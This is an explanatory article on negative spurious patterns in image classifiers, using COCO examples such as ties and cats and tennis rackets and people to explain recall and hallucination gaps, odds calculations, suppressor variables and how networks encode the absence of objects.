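# Negative spurious patterns in image classifiers

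## How image classifiers come to rely on surrounding objects

An image classifier is a program that predicts what a photograph contains, such as a tennis racket, a pair of skis or a malignant mole. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of labelled examples. They often learn an object's usual surroundings as well as its appearance. If nearly every racket in the examples is in someone's hand, the classifier can come to use the person as evidence of a racket. Researchers call this reliance a spurious pattern, because whether a photograph contains a racket doesn't depend on whether it contains a person, and other photographs may show either one alone.

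Most research on surrounding objects concerns those that raise the score for a label. In a negative spurious pattern, the surrounding object lowers the score, as when one classifier gave "tie" a lower score if a cat was present. Both kinds of pattern depend on how the classifier turns pixels into answers and on which objects appear together in its training photographs.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

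A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces one number for each label. The sigmoid function converts each label's number into a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold, commonly 0.5, turns that score into a yes or a no.

*Neural networks*, a chapter of Google's machine learning course, describes two ways a network with many labels can produce its scores. The first applies the sigmoid to each output separately, so the scores need not add up to 1, and a single photograph can get a yes for "racket", "person" and "dog", or a no for all of them. The second applies softmax, a function that forces the scores to add up to 1. Softmax suits cases where only one label can be right, such as a choice between apple, orange, pear and grape.

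Softmax scores sum to one, so evidence for one label lowers the scores of the others. The COCO classifiers described below instead score each label separately, so any effect that a person in the photograph has on the racket score, upward or downward, must come from training.

### What training rewards

During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores for a photograph with the correct labels and adjusts the network's internal weights to shrink the error. The usual measure of error for yes-or-no labels is binary cross-entropy. If the classifier gives a label the score p, the penalty is −log p when the object is present and −log(1 − p) when it is absent. When a racket is present, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore receive large penalties, and anything in the image that moves the score in the right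 direction reduces the penalty.

The training penalty does not depend on which pixels affected the score. Labels usually state which objects a photograph contains but not where they are, so the pixels of a player's arm can serve as evidence for "racket" just as the strings can. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, and that developers have little control over which of them training will find. They illustrate this with a classifier meant to tell cows from camels. Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a function that relies largely on the colour of the ground does well on the training examples but mistakes a cow on sand for a camel.

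Ordinary testing does not expose the problem either. Developers usually hold back some of the collected photographs as a test set, so the same objects tend to appear together in the test photographs as in the training ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a car classifier that uses the highway behind the car. Its accuracy stays high as long as cars and highways also appear together in the test photographs.

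### Why objects occur together in COCO

Much of the research on surrounding objects uses one collection of photographs, COCO (Common Objects in Context). Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) wanted everyday scenes rather than the neat, centred product shots that an image search for a single object tends to return. They searched Flickr, a site where amateurs post photographs, for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car". The results usually contained several other kinds of object.

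The finished collection has 328,000 images. On average, each image shows 7.7 objects from 3.5 categories. Only 10% of the images contain a single category, compared with more than 60% in the older collections ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. The 2014 release covered 80 of the 91 categories the team had chosen. Paid workers marked which categories each image contained and traced the outline of individual objects. These outlines later made it possible to cut one object out of a photograph and leave the rest.

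COCO was designed to show objects together, and some objects appear far more often with a particular companion than without it. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels for things like road and ceiling, skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. The team trained a standard classifier on COCO-Stuff and measured its average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the classifier ranks images with the object above images without it. Average precision for skis was 91.5 when a person was present and 2.8 when nobody was. For tennis rackets, it was 97.6 with a person and 53.5 without. Across the 20 categories that depended most on a companion, the mean was 66.2 with the companion and 24.5 without it.

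Average precision also tends to fall when the object is rare in the test images, so part of these differences may arise because lone skis are rare rather than because of how the classifier handles them. Counting right and wrong answers separately for each combination of objects avoids this problem.

### The tennis racket and the person

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) examines how a COCO classifier detects tennis rackets. The racket is the target, which is the object the classifier must report as present or absent. The person is the cue, which is another object in the image that influences the classifier's answer about the target. A spurious pattern is the classifier's reliance on a cue that does not make the label true and may not appear with the target in other images.

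Any collection of photographs can be divided into four groups by whether each photograph contains the target and whether it contains the cue. The table shows these groups with rackets as the target and people as the cue. Plumb and colleagues measured the accuracies. The shares of images and errors are calculated from their rounded counts, in which 3% of COCO images contain a racket, 54% contain a person, and 99% of the racket images also contain a person.

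| Image group | Share of all images | Correct answers about the racket | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target with cue (racket and person) | about 3% | 86.6% | about 59% |
| Target without cue (racket, no person) | about 0.03% | 41.2% | about 3% |
| Cue without target (person, no racket) | about 51% | 99.5% | about 38% |
| Neither | about 46% | close to 100% | close to none |

Training favours the cue because, by the same counts, about 5.5% of photographs with people contain a racket, compared with less than 0.2% of those without. A person alone is weak evidence of a racket, and a classifier that answered "racket" whenever it detected a person would usually be wrong. But if the image also contains a blurred oval or part of a tennis court, the presence of a person can raise an uncertain score above the threshold.

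Two differences in accuracy between the groups summarise the harm from relying on the cue. The recall gap is the accuracy on images of the target with the cue minus the accuracy on images of the target without it. Here it is 86.6 minus 41.2, or 45.4 percentage points. The classifier finds most rackets when a person is in the picture and misses most of them when nobody is. The hallucination gap is the accuracy on images with neither object minus the accuracy on images with the cue alone. It measures how much the cue adds to false alarms. Here it is 0.5 percentage points, and all the false alarms occurred in images with people.

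The half-point difference matters even next to the 45-point one because it applies to a much larger group of images. In 10,000 COCO images, about three would show a racket without a person, and the classifier would miss roughly two of them. About 5,100 would show a person without a racket, and a 0.5% error rate on those would produce around 25 false alarms. Plumb and colleagues report that roughly 40% of the classifier's errors came from this group. They therefore judge changes in the hallucination gap relative to its starting size, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 counts as a reduction by half.

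The large gap also calls for some caution. Rackets without people are so scarce that a test set may hold only a handful, so the team added pictures from Google Images to any group that was too small until it had at least 30. With 30 images, an accuracy near 41% has a standard error of about nine points, so chance could noticeably shift the recall gap but could hardly produce a gap of 45 points. Photographs of lone objects may also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues noticed that skateboards without riders appear from a wider range of viewpoints than skateboards with riders, which may make them harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the rider. The gaps are consistent with reliance on a cue but do not prove it. To test for that reliance, Plumb and colleagues removed the people from racket images and checked whether the classifier's answer changed.

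### When context is evidence and when it is a fault

A classifier can reasonably use an object's surroundings to identify it. A grey smudge at the end of a tennis player's arm is probably a racket, and a person would make the same inference. Lin and colleagues collected crowded scenes partly because many objects are too small or too ambiguous to identify without their context.

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against calling every frequent combination of an object and its surroundings spurious. They compared classifiers on whole images and on crops that contained little more than the object. SigLIP2, a model trained on images and accompanying text, lost about 5 points of accuracy on ImageNet when given only the crop. ConvNeXt, a conventional classifier, lost almost nothing on ImageNet and gained 13.6 points on ObjectNet, a test set that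 places household objects against unusual backgrounds. Neither figure measures the effect of the background alone. The cropping software sometimes picked out the wrong region, which could account for some of SigLIP2's loss. Simply cropping to the centre of the picture gave ConvNeXt 11.8 of the 13.6 points, so much of its gain may come from enlarging the object. Even so, the same surroundings can help with one set of photographs and hurt with another.

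Researchers use the word "spurious" in several senses, so the word alone does not distinguish these cases. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, but Bell and Wang surveyed machine learning papers and found that very few used this definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, would hold in new data, would be used by a human, or would harm anyone. The statistical definition would also count some useful predictors as spurious. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one reliably predicts the other and will continue to, even though neither causes the other.

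People and rackets have no such guarantee, and the most important criterion for classifiers is whether the correlation will hold in new images. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) add a practical sign that a correlation is harmful, which is that the surrounding object alone is enough to trigger the label. They found that some ImageNet classifiers, in which the labels compete, assigned "hummingbird" to pictures of a bird feeder with no bird, and even to pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" was one of the available labels.

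Relying on a cue becomes a fault when the mix of images changes. The racket classifier finds about 86% of rackets in COCO. Assuming its accuracy within each group stays the same, it would find 64% if half of the racket photographs had no person in them, and 41% in a shop's catalogue of rackets on a white background. Under the same assumption, if every photograph showed a person, false alarms would occur in 0.5% of the images without a racket, nearly twice the rate on COCO. Plumb and colleagues concede that removing a spurious pattern may not be worth the trouble if the mix is certain to stay the same.

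The ski and racket figures come from networks of the early 2020s, but some newer models are also sensitive to surroundings. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five object detectors, programs that also mark where each object is, including several recent designs. The researchers cut single objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto other natural backgrounds that contained no detectable objects. The detectors missed between 90% and 227% more objects than in the original photographs, while false alarms fell. Because pasting can leave visible traces, the researchers also ranked objects in unedited photographs by how often each kind of object occurs in that kind of scene. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the most typical fifth than in the middle, so a familiar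 setting did not guarantee better detection.

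## What a negative spurious pattern is

In COCO photographs, ties usually appear on people and seldom appear with cats. Plumb and colleagues found that a classifier trained on these photographs relied on both people and cats to detect ties. A person in the image raised the scores for "tie" and "tennis racket", while a cat lowered the score for "tie". The researchers called the reliance on people a positive spurious pattern and the reliance on cats a negative one, in which the classifier learns that the presence of a cat means there is no tie.

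A cat lowers the score for a tie, but the classifier can still detect a large, clear one. More exactly, a cue counts against the target in an image if the target's score is lower with the cue than in a version of the same image without it. A negative spurious pattern is a general tendency for a cue to lower the target's score even though the cue does nothing to rule the target out.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) apply the same comparison to single units, the small calculations that make up a network's layers. Let x be the rest of the image, and let C be 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A unit f encodes the absence of the concept if f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0), meaning the unit is less active when the concept is present. The definition also covers the network's final outputs, so if the score for the class "tie" falls when a cat appears, that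 output encodes the absence of cats. The effect is defined relative to x because a cue can matter a great deal in one photograph and hardly at all in another.

Encoded absences are often useful. Hesse and colleagues give the example of telling an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel, where it helps to check that the spaniel's features are missing. A spaniel's snout is good evidence that a dog is not a setter, but a cat is poor evidence that an image contains no tie, since a man in a tie can hold a cat and people put ties on cats.

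### Ties without people and ties with cats

A later paper with the same first author makes the term easy to misread. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied blindspots, which are describable groups of images on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest. They cited the tie class as the earlier paper's example of a negative spurious pattern and listed two blindspots for it, "ties without people" and "ties with cats".

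Both are blindspots, but only "ties with cats" follows from the negative pattern. The classifier misses ties without people because people raise the score and none are present. This missing-cue failure results from a positive pattern. The same paper lists other failures of this type, such as baseball gloves without people and cups without dining tables. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues mention that the tie class has two spurious patterns, so they may not have meant "ties without people" as an example of the negative one. But a reader who takes it as one will start using "negative" for any failure that involves something missing.

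In the images they examined, the ties with cats were a subset of the ties without people. A wrong answer on a photograph of a cat wearing a tie could therefore be due to either the cat or the lack of a person. Adding a cat to a portrait of a man in a tie would help distinguish these explanations, because the score should fall if the cat matters but stay the same if only the missing person does.

### Which errors each pattern causes

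A positive cue pushes the answer towards yes, so it prevents some misses and causes some false alarms. A negative cue does the reverse. The table shows the effects on the four image groups, comparing each group to the one that differs from it only in the cue.

| Image group | Positive pattern (tie and person) | Negative pattern (tie and cat) |
|---|---|---|
| Target with cue | Fewer misses | More misses |
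| Target without cue | More misses | Fewer misses |
| Cue without target | More false alarms | Fewer false alarms |
| Neither | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
| Sign of the recall gap | Positive | Negative |
| Sign of the hallucination gap | Positive | Negative |

Both patterns therefore lead to errors when the cue is absent. The classifier misses targets when a positive cue is absent, but raises false alarms when a negative cue is absent, because nothing lowers the score when some other object looks a bit like a tie. A report that a classifier "fails when the cue is absent" doesn't show whether the cue is positive or negative unless it also gives the type of error.

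These errors make both gaps negative. The recall gap is negative because cats make ties harder to detect, so accuracy is lower on images with a tie and a cat than on images with a tie alone. The hallucination gap is negative because the classifier raises fewer false alarms when a cat is present, so accuracy is higher on images with a cat alone than on images with neither object.

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar used these signs to check the patterns they had found in COCO. They expected, and generally found, positive gaps where the two objects appear together more often than chance and negative gaps where they appear together less often. They also summarise a gap over many thresholds by averaging its absolute value. This average can show that a classifier's reliance on a cue has weakened, but not whether the cue helped or hurt.

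### An invented example

A small formula makes the two patterns easier to compare. Suppose a classifier has already worked out which objects are in a photograph, and that it computes its tie score as

score = sigmoid(−4 + 3 × tie + 2 × person − 2 × cat)

Here "tie", "person" and "cat" are each 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is not, and the weights are invented. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier outputs yes when the sum is above zero.

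| Photograph | Sum | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie and person | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Tie alone | −1 | 0.27 | No (miss) |
| Tie, person and cat | −1 | 0.27 | No (miss) |
| Tie and cat | −3 | 0.05 | No (miss) |

The tie alone and the tie with both a person and a cat each score 0.27, but for different reasons. The lone tie lacks the 2 points that a person would add, while the tie with both gets those points and loses them to the cat. The classifier would recognize the first tie if a person were added and the second if the cat were removed. The tie with a cat and no person has both problems and scores only 0.05. Counting only right and wrong answers hides these differences because all three photographs are misses.

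The formula can produce false alarms too. Suppose a scarf looks enough like a tie to add 2.5 to the sum. An image of a person in a scarf then has a sum of 0.5 and a score of 0.62, so the classifier reports a tie. Adding a cat to the image lowers the sum to −1.5 and the score to 0.18, and the false alarm disappears. The false alarm depends on the person being present and the cat being absent, so both patterns contribute to it.

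### Are the two patterns really the same?

The formula has an equivalent version with no negative weight on any object. Let "no cat" be 1 if the photograph has no cat and 0 if it has one. Taking away 2 for a cat gives the same result as taking away 2 from every photograph and giving it back to those without a cat. The formula becomes

score = sigmoid(−6 + 3 × tie + 2 × person + 2 × no cat)

A tie with a person and no cat gets −6 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 1, which again gives a score of 0.73. Every other combination also keeps its old score. The negative pattern with the cue "cat" is now a positive pattern with the cue "no cat".

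The same step works in the other direction. With "no person" as a cue, the formula is sigmoid(−2 + 3 × tie − 2 × no person − 2 × cat), so a missing person and a present cat each subtract 2 points. In this form, "ties without people" and "ties with cats" look like two examples of the same thing, which may be why the looser usage seems natural.

This doesn't depend on the formula being a sum. We can describe how any classifier uses a yes-or-no cue equally well in terms of the cue's absence. The groups with and without the cue then swap, and both gaps change sign. By this argument, positive and negative patterns differ only in whether we name the cue or its absence, and any method that handles one should handle the other.

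The argument works almost perfectly in some cases, such as CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers often use to study spurious patterns. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on it to tell blond hair from dark. Average accuracy on test photographs was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst group, blond men, was 41.1%. This is because about 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 22,880 blond women, 71,629 women with other hair colours, 1,387 blond men and 66,874 other men.

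The classifier may miss blond men because it treats a woman's face as evidence for blond hair and that evidence is absent, or because it treats a man's face as evidence against blond hair. From the four counts, the correlation between "blond" and "woman" is 0.31, and between "blond" and "man" it is −0.31. The collection labels every person as either a woman or a man, so both explanations fit exactly the same photographs, and no measurement of the classifier's accuracy could distinguish them.

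Even here the two descriptions are not equally informative. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) searched a CelebA classifier for spurious cues by comparing its weights for each label with the numerical representations of many words. They found "man" among the cues for hair that is not blond, but found no cues for blond hair. They attribute this to feminine features not inclining the classifier either way. The training counts support this explanation. The training set has one blond person for about every 6 who are not blond. The ratio is one to 3 among women, a modest change, and one to 48 among men. Relative to the overall ratio, a man's face is therefore much stronger evidence about hair color than a woman's.

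Comparison with the typical photograph matters even more for the cat. In the original formula, the constant −4 is the sum for a photograph with no tie, person or cat. In the rewritten formula, the constant −6 is the sum for a photograph with a cat but no tie or person. Few COCO photographs contain cats, so the rewritten formula starts from an unusual photograph and adds 2 points to nearly all the others. Having no cat is the default for photographs with and without ties, and people don't normally think of a default as something in the picture that a classifier might be using.

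The default also has no location. In CelebA, the opposite of a woman's face is a man's face, which a researcher can see and mark, but the opposite of a cat is anything else. Many tools for examining classifiers rely on attribution, a score for how much each part of an image raised or lowered a given output. In a portrait of a man in a tie, attribution can mark the man's face as having raised the tie score, but it can't mark the missing cat, which has no pixels. As Hesse and colleagues point out, an attribution method can show a cue's negative effect only in an image that contains the cue, and images of the target usually don't contain such cues.

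Editing the photograph is difficult for a similar reason. To test a positive cue, a researcher can take a photograph that the classifier gets right, cover the person and see whether the answer changes. A correctly classified photograph of a tie usually has no cat to cover, so the researcher has to either paste one in, deciding which cat to use and where to put it, or find one of the rare photographs that contain both. Removing the cat from one of those photographs leaves a hole, and whatever fills the hole may affect the score. Hesse and colleagues accept this as a limit on their definition, since nobody can change one concept in a natural image and keep everything else exactly the same.

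They also note that tables of data can avoid the problem, because a table can have a column for cats that records "no" as explicitly as "yes". The relabelling argument is correct for a classifier that receives this kind of input, such as a list of objects. But an image classifier receives pixels, and its network must respond to cats before their absence can make any difference. So although the two patterns cause mirror-image errors, they need not be equally easy to learn or to find.

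### Negative correlations and negative effects

"Negative" can describe the photographs or the classifier. Two objects are negatively correlated in the photographs if they appear together less often than they would by chance, and a cue has a negative effect on the classifier if its presence lowers the score. Cats and ties in COCO fit both descriptions, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar largely sort their patterns by the correlation in the photographs. Păduraru and colleagues define one kind of spurious correlation as a property of the dataset and another as a property of the classifier, and they call a cue positive or negative according to whether its presence raises or lowers the probability that the classifier predicts the label. Defining "negative" by this effect suits a pattern better, because a pattern is something a classifier does.

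The distinction matters because a classifier may not use a correlation in its training data. Plumb and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 photographs for 13 pairs of objects and varied how often the two objects appeared together. For 5 of the pairs, the classifier made little use of the correlation. Even when the training photographs nearly always showed both objects or neither, it lost little or no accuracy on a balanced distribution, a mix of images in which the cue is equally common with and without the target.

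A classifier can also rely on a cue that has almost no correlation with the target. In the full COCO collection, people are about as common in photographs with toothbrushes as in photographs generally, and the same is true of sheep and birds. Both pairs were among the 29 in which removing the cue changed the classifier's answer at least 40% of the time. The correlations for these pairs are too weak to have a meaningful sign, and the 40% figure doesn't show whether the cue's effect is positive or negative because it counts changes in both directions. In an image that contains the target, a change from yes to no when the cue is removed suggests a positive effect, and a change from no to yes suggests a negative one.

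A negative weight can arise without a negative correlation when an input is what statisticians call a suppressor, a variable that carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model correct another variable that does. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model predicts the disease better if it adjusts for age. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reduces the idea to two inputs. The first is the signal plus a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the second input has a weight of −1 even though it is unrelated to the signal.

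Something like this could happen in a classifier that detects ties partly by their stripes, even if cats are just as common in photographs with ties as in those without. Tabby cats also have stripes, so the classifier is more accurate if it subtracts from the tie score whenever it detects a cat. The weight on "cat" is then negative, but adding a tabby to a photograph would not change the tie score, because the extra stripes cancel out the subtraction. By the definition used here, this is not a negative spurious pattern. Adding a plain grey cat would lower the score, because there are no extra stripes to offset the subtraction, and the classifier would miss a tie near the threshold. The grey cat therefore has a negative effect, although cats and ties were never negatively correlated. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target could act as suppressors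 in photographs.

Competition between labels can also cause a negative effect. Păduraru and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 competing labels. They used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier labelled all the pictures without firemen correctly. It labelled 5.3% of the pictures with firemen "peafowl" and 93.4% "fire truck", although none showed a fire truck.

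By their definition, firemen are a negative cue for "peafowl", but the classifier may not have learned any link between the two. Suppose the network gives "peafowl" a value of 5 and "fire truck" a value of 0 before softmax converts the values into scores that add up to 1. With only these two labels, the peafowl score is 99%. If firemen raise the "fire truck" value to 8 and don't change the "peafowl" value, the peafowl score drops to 5%. A positive pattern for one label has therefore lowered the score of another. The bird feeder that made classifiers predict "hummingbird" can make them misclassify a bee in the same way, although Neuhaus and colleagues define a harmful spurious feature only by the label that it triggers.

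The COCO classifier scores each label separately, so if a cat lowers the tie score, the network must have learned to treat cats, or something that appears with them, as evidence against ties.

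## Why training rewards attention to absences, and how a network encodes them

Lowering the tie score when a cat is present can help a classifier if ties are rarer in photographs with cats. The object counts in COCO show how much rarer they are, and how much a classifier could gain from detecting that a cat or a person is absent. The possible gain is very different for cats and people.

### How much a cat or a person changes the odds

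According to Plumb and colleagues, ties appear in 3% of COCO images. People appear in 54% of all images and in 95% of images with a tie. Cats appear in 4% of all images and in about 1.4% of images with a tie.

Suppose an observer has to guess whether a photograph contains a tie and learns only one fact about it, such as whether it contains a person. Before learning anything, the observer should put the odds of a tie at 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32. By Bayes' rule, the new fact multiplies those odds by

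P(fact | tie) / P(fact | no tie)

where P(fact | tie) is the share of photographs with a tie for which the fact is true, and P(fact | no tie) is the same share among photographs without a tie.

Out of 1,000 photographs, 30 contain a tie, 540 contain a person and 28.5 (95% of 30) contain both. That leaves 511.5 photographs with a person among the 970 without a tie, or 52.7%. The presence of a person therefore multiplies the odds of a tie by 0.95 / 0.527, or about 1.8, while the absence of a person multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.473, or about 0.11.

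The same steps work for cats. Out of 1,000 photographs, 40 contain a cat and about 0.4 contain both a cat and a tie. So 39.6 of the 970 photographs without a tie, or 4.1%, contain a cat. The presence of a cat multiplies the odds of a tie by 0.0136 / 0.0408, or about 0.33, and the absence of a cat multiplies them by 0.986 / 0.959, or about 1.03.

| What the observer learns | Share of photographs with a tie | Share of photographs without a tie | Odds of a tie multiplied by | Chance of a tie afterwards |
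|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a person | 95% | 52.7% | 1.8 | 5.3% |
| There is no person | 5% | 47.3% | 0.11 | 0.3% |
| There is a cat | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.33 | 1.0% |
| There is no cat | 98.6% | 95.9% | 1.03 | 3.1% |

The inputs are rounded, which matters most for the small shares. The 95% could be between 94.5% and 95.5%, so the multiplier for a missing person is between about 0.10 and 0.12. Plumb and colleagues print the share of tie images with a cat as 0.01, which would give a multiplier of 0.24 for a cat. The 1.4% used here comes from the bias, a more precise figure in the same table that is explained below.

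The absence of a person is the strongest evidence of the four. It cuts the odds of a tie by a factor of about nine, because nearly every tie in COCO appears with a person. The absence of a cat is almost no evidence, because 96% of photographs have no cat. Even if no photograph in COCO showed a cat and a tie together, learning that there was no cat would raise the odds of a tie by only about 4%. The absence of a rare object can raise a target's odds only slightly, even when its presence is strong evidence against the target.

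The calculation also shows how much training rewards each cue. A classifier that gave every photograph a tie score of 0.03 would have an average cross-entropy penalty of about 0.135. Adjusting the score for whether there is a person would reduce that penalty by almost 10%, while adjusting it for whether there is a cat would reduce it by about 0.3%. The reduction is roughly 35 times as large for the person, mainly because so few photographs contain cats. The classifier that Plumb and colleagues studied still relied on cats.

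These figures apply to an observer who knows only one fact about the photograph. Someone who already knew whether it contained a person might learn less from the cat. Suppose ties depended only on people, and cats mattered only because fewer people appear with them. Then a cat would still multiply the odds of a tie by 0.33 if 14% of cat photographs contained a person. The counts for ties and cats alone can't show whether a cat is still evidence against a tie once the observer knows whether a person is present.

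### Why correlation doesn't settle which cues a classifier uses

Plumb and colleagues measure how far two objects are from appearing independently with a quantity they call bias:

bias = (P(cue | target) − P(cue)) / P(cue)

A bias of 0 means the cue is as common in images of the target as in images generally, and a bias of −1 means the two never appear together. The bias for ties and cats is −0.66, so cats are 66% less common in images with ties than in images generally. This gives the figure above of about 1.4% (4% × 0.34). The bias for ties and people is 0.76.

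Biases are hard to compare between cues because the upper limit depends on how common the cue is. People appear in 54% of images, so no target can have a bias above about 0.85 with people. A missing dining table is weaker evidence against a fork than a missing person is against a tie, even though the bias is 6.56 for forks and dining tables and only 0.76 for ties and people. By the same calculation as before, a missing dining table multiplies the odds of a fork by about 0.26.

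The sign of the bias determines whether training initially raises or lowers the cue's weight. If a simple classifier receives a list of objects and starts by giving every image the same score, equal to the target's overall frequency, the first step of training changes the cue's weight in proportion to P(target) × P(cue) × bias. When the target is a tie, this product is about 0.012 for people and −0.0008 for cats, so the weight on people rises about 15 times as fast as the weight on cats falls. As the classifier gets better at detecting the ties themselves, its errors shrink and training changes both weights less. The remaining changes come mostly from images in which the tie is hard to see.

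A real network doesn't receive a list of objects, and its behaviour follows the bias only loosely. A classifier can rely on a cue that has almost no correlation with the target, as it did for toothbrush and person (bias −0.01) and bird and sheep (bias 0.00). In the toothbrush case, this may be because "person" is too broad a category. COCO shows people in many sizes and poses, but a hand near an open mouth is much rarer and is probably more common with toothbrushes. A classifier could rely on that combination, and covering the person would remove it.

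Correlation isn't sufficient either. Plumb and colleagues tested 13 pairs, and the classifiers for 5 of them made little use of the correlation. The team rejected those 5 based on results under strong positive correlation, so the results don't show how often classifiers ignore strong negative correlations.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains such mismatches by distinguishing a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the label with a set reliability. When the circle was larger, a standard network, ResNet-18, relied on its colour more than the best possible classifier would have, even when the square's colour was more reliable.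 In simpler artificial data, linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it.

People and cats usually cover more of a photograph than a tie does, so both may be easier for a network to use than the tie itself. A missing cat covers no pixels, and a network can use its absence only by first learning to detect cats. Correlation with the true label also matters. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network's shortcut was more available when this correlation was stronger.

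A classifier can keep using a cue even when it could detect the target reliably without it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) tested this with a linear classifier that had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, which the shapes alone were enough to do perfectly. The experiment added one extra input, which stood for something like a background colour. The share of training images in which this input agreed with the correct answer varied from half to all, while in the test images it always disagreed. The stronger the correlation in training, the lower the test accuracy.

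Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two kinds of imbalance. The first is geometric. A large, varied group of examples is harder to separate by shape than a small one, so a classifier can use the cue for the majority and fit the few exceptions individually. The second is statistical. When exceptions are rare, training takes a long time to remove the weight it placed on the cue early on. In similarly easy tasks without either imbalance, the classifiers they studied didn't rely on the cue. Images of ties with cats are this kind of exception in COCO. They make up about 0.04% of the dataset, so getting all of them wrong adds very little to a classifier's overall error.

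### How a network responds to something that is missing

Hesse and colleagues show that a unit in a network can encode the absence of a concept if it has some source of positive activation and a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept.

Suppose one unit responds to shirt collars and another to cats, and a unit in the next layer computes

activation = max(0, collar − cat)

The max function, known as ReLU, turns negative values into zero. If the image contains a collar and no cat, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If it contains both, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. The unit therefore encodes the presence of a collar and the absence of a cat. If the image contains no collar, the result is 0 with or without a cat, because there is no activation for the cat to reduce. The unit therefore needs a source of positive activation, which can be another feature (here, the collar), an average over the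 previous layer, or a constant that the network adds to every sum.

Animal brains contain similar arrangements. Hesse and colleagues compare their construction to a model of motion detection in fruit flies, in which a neuron's response is the amount of rightward motion minus leftward motion. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in the visual cortex of macaques and mice that become more active for one visual feature and less active for another. These neurons tend to fire steadily even when the animal looks at a blank grey screen, so their activity can fall. Most of the evidence comes from networks that the researchers trained to predict each neuron's responses, because no animal could view the million or so images they screened.

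To check that training can produce an encoded absence on its own, Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network on artificial images. The images were 32×32 pixels and mostly black, with 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red and blue. Half of them also had one green pixel. The network had to assign images with a green pixel to class 1 and the rest to class 2. It had two layers with two channels each, where a channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at every position. Training didn't always succeed, so the team ran it five times and kept the best network.

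In that network, one channel responded to green and the other to red and blue. The class 2 output had a positive connection from the red-and-blue channel and a negative one from the green channel, just as in the construction. Its average activation was 0.22 on images without green and fell to −0.11 when the researchers added a green pixel. The network had no bias terms, so both outputs would be zero for an all-black image. A lack of green therefore raised the class 2 score only relative to images with green, and the positive activation had to come from red and blue pixels.

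The output for class 1 had the opposite connections, so red pixels lowered it. Hesse and colleagues drew the number of red and blue pixels from the same range for both classes, so it was unrelated to the correct class. Even this tiny network learned to respond to an absence that gave no information about the answer, as well as to the absence that solved the task.

### Pasting patches into ImageNet photographs

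Hesse and colleagues then looked for encoded absences in three networks trained on ImageNet. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into squares and combines information across them.

For each channel or unit in the last layer before classification, the team found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the activation again. Some patches were random pieces of other photographs, and others were among the pieces that activated the channel most or least. Any pasted patch hides part of the photograph and adds unnatural edges, so the random patches show how much pasting alone changes the activation.

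| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch reduced the average activation by 10% and a least activating patch reduced it by 68%. In ResNet-50 the reductions were 11% and 83%. The figures for ViT-B/16 aren't directly comparable. The unit that normally summarises the image barely reacted to the patches, so the team instead recorded the lowest activation at any position. The least activating patches lowered that value by 0.10, compared with 0.04 for random ones.

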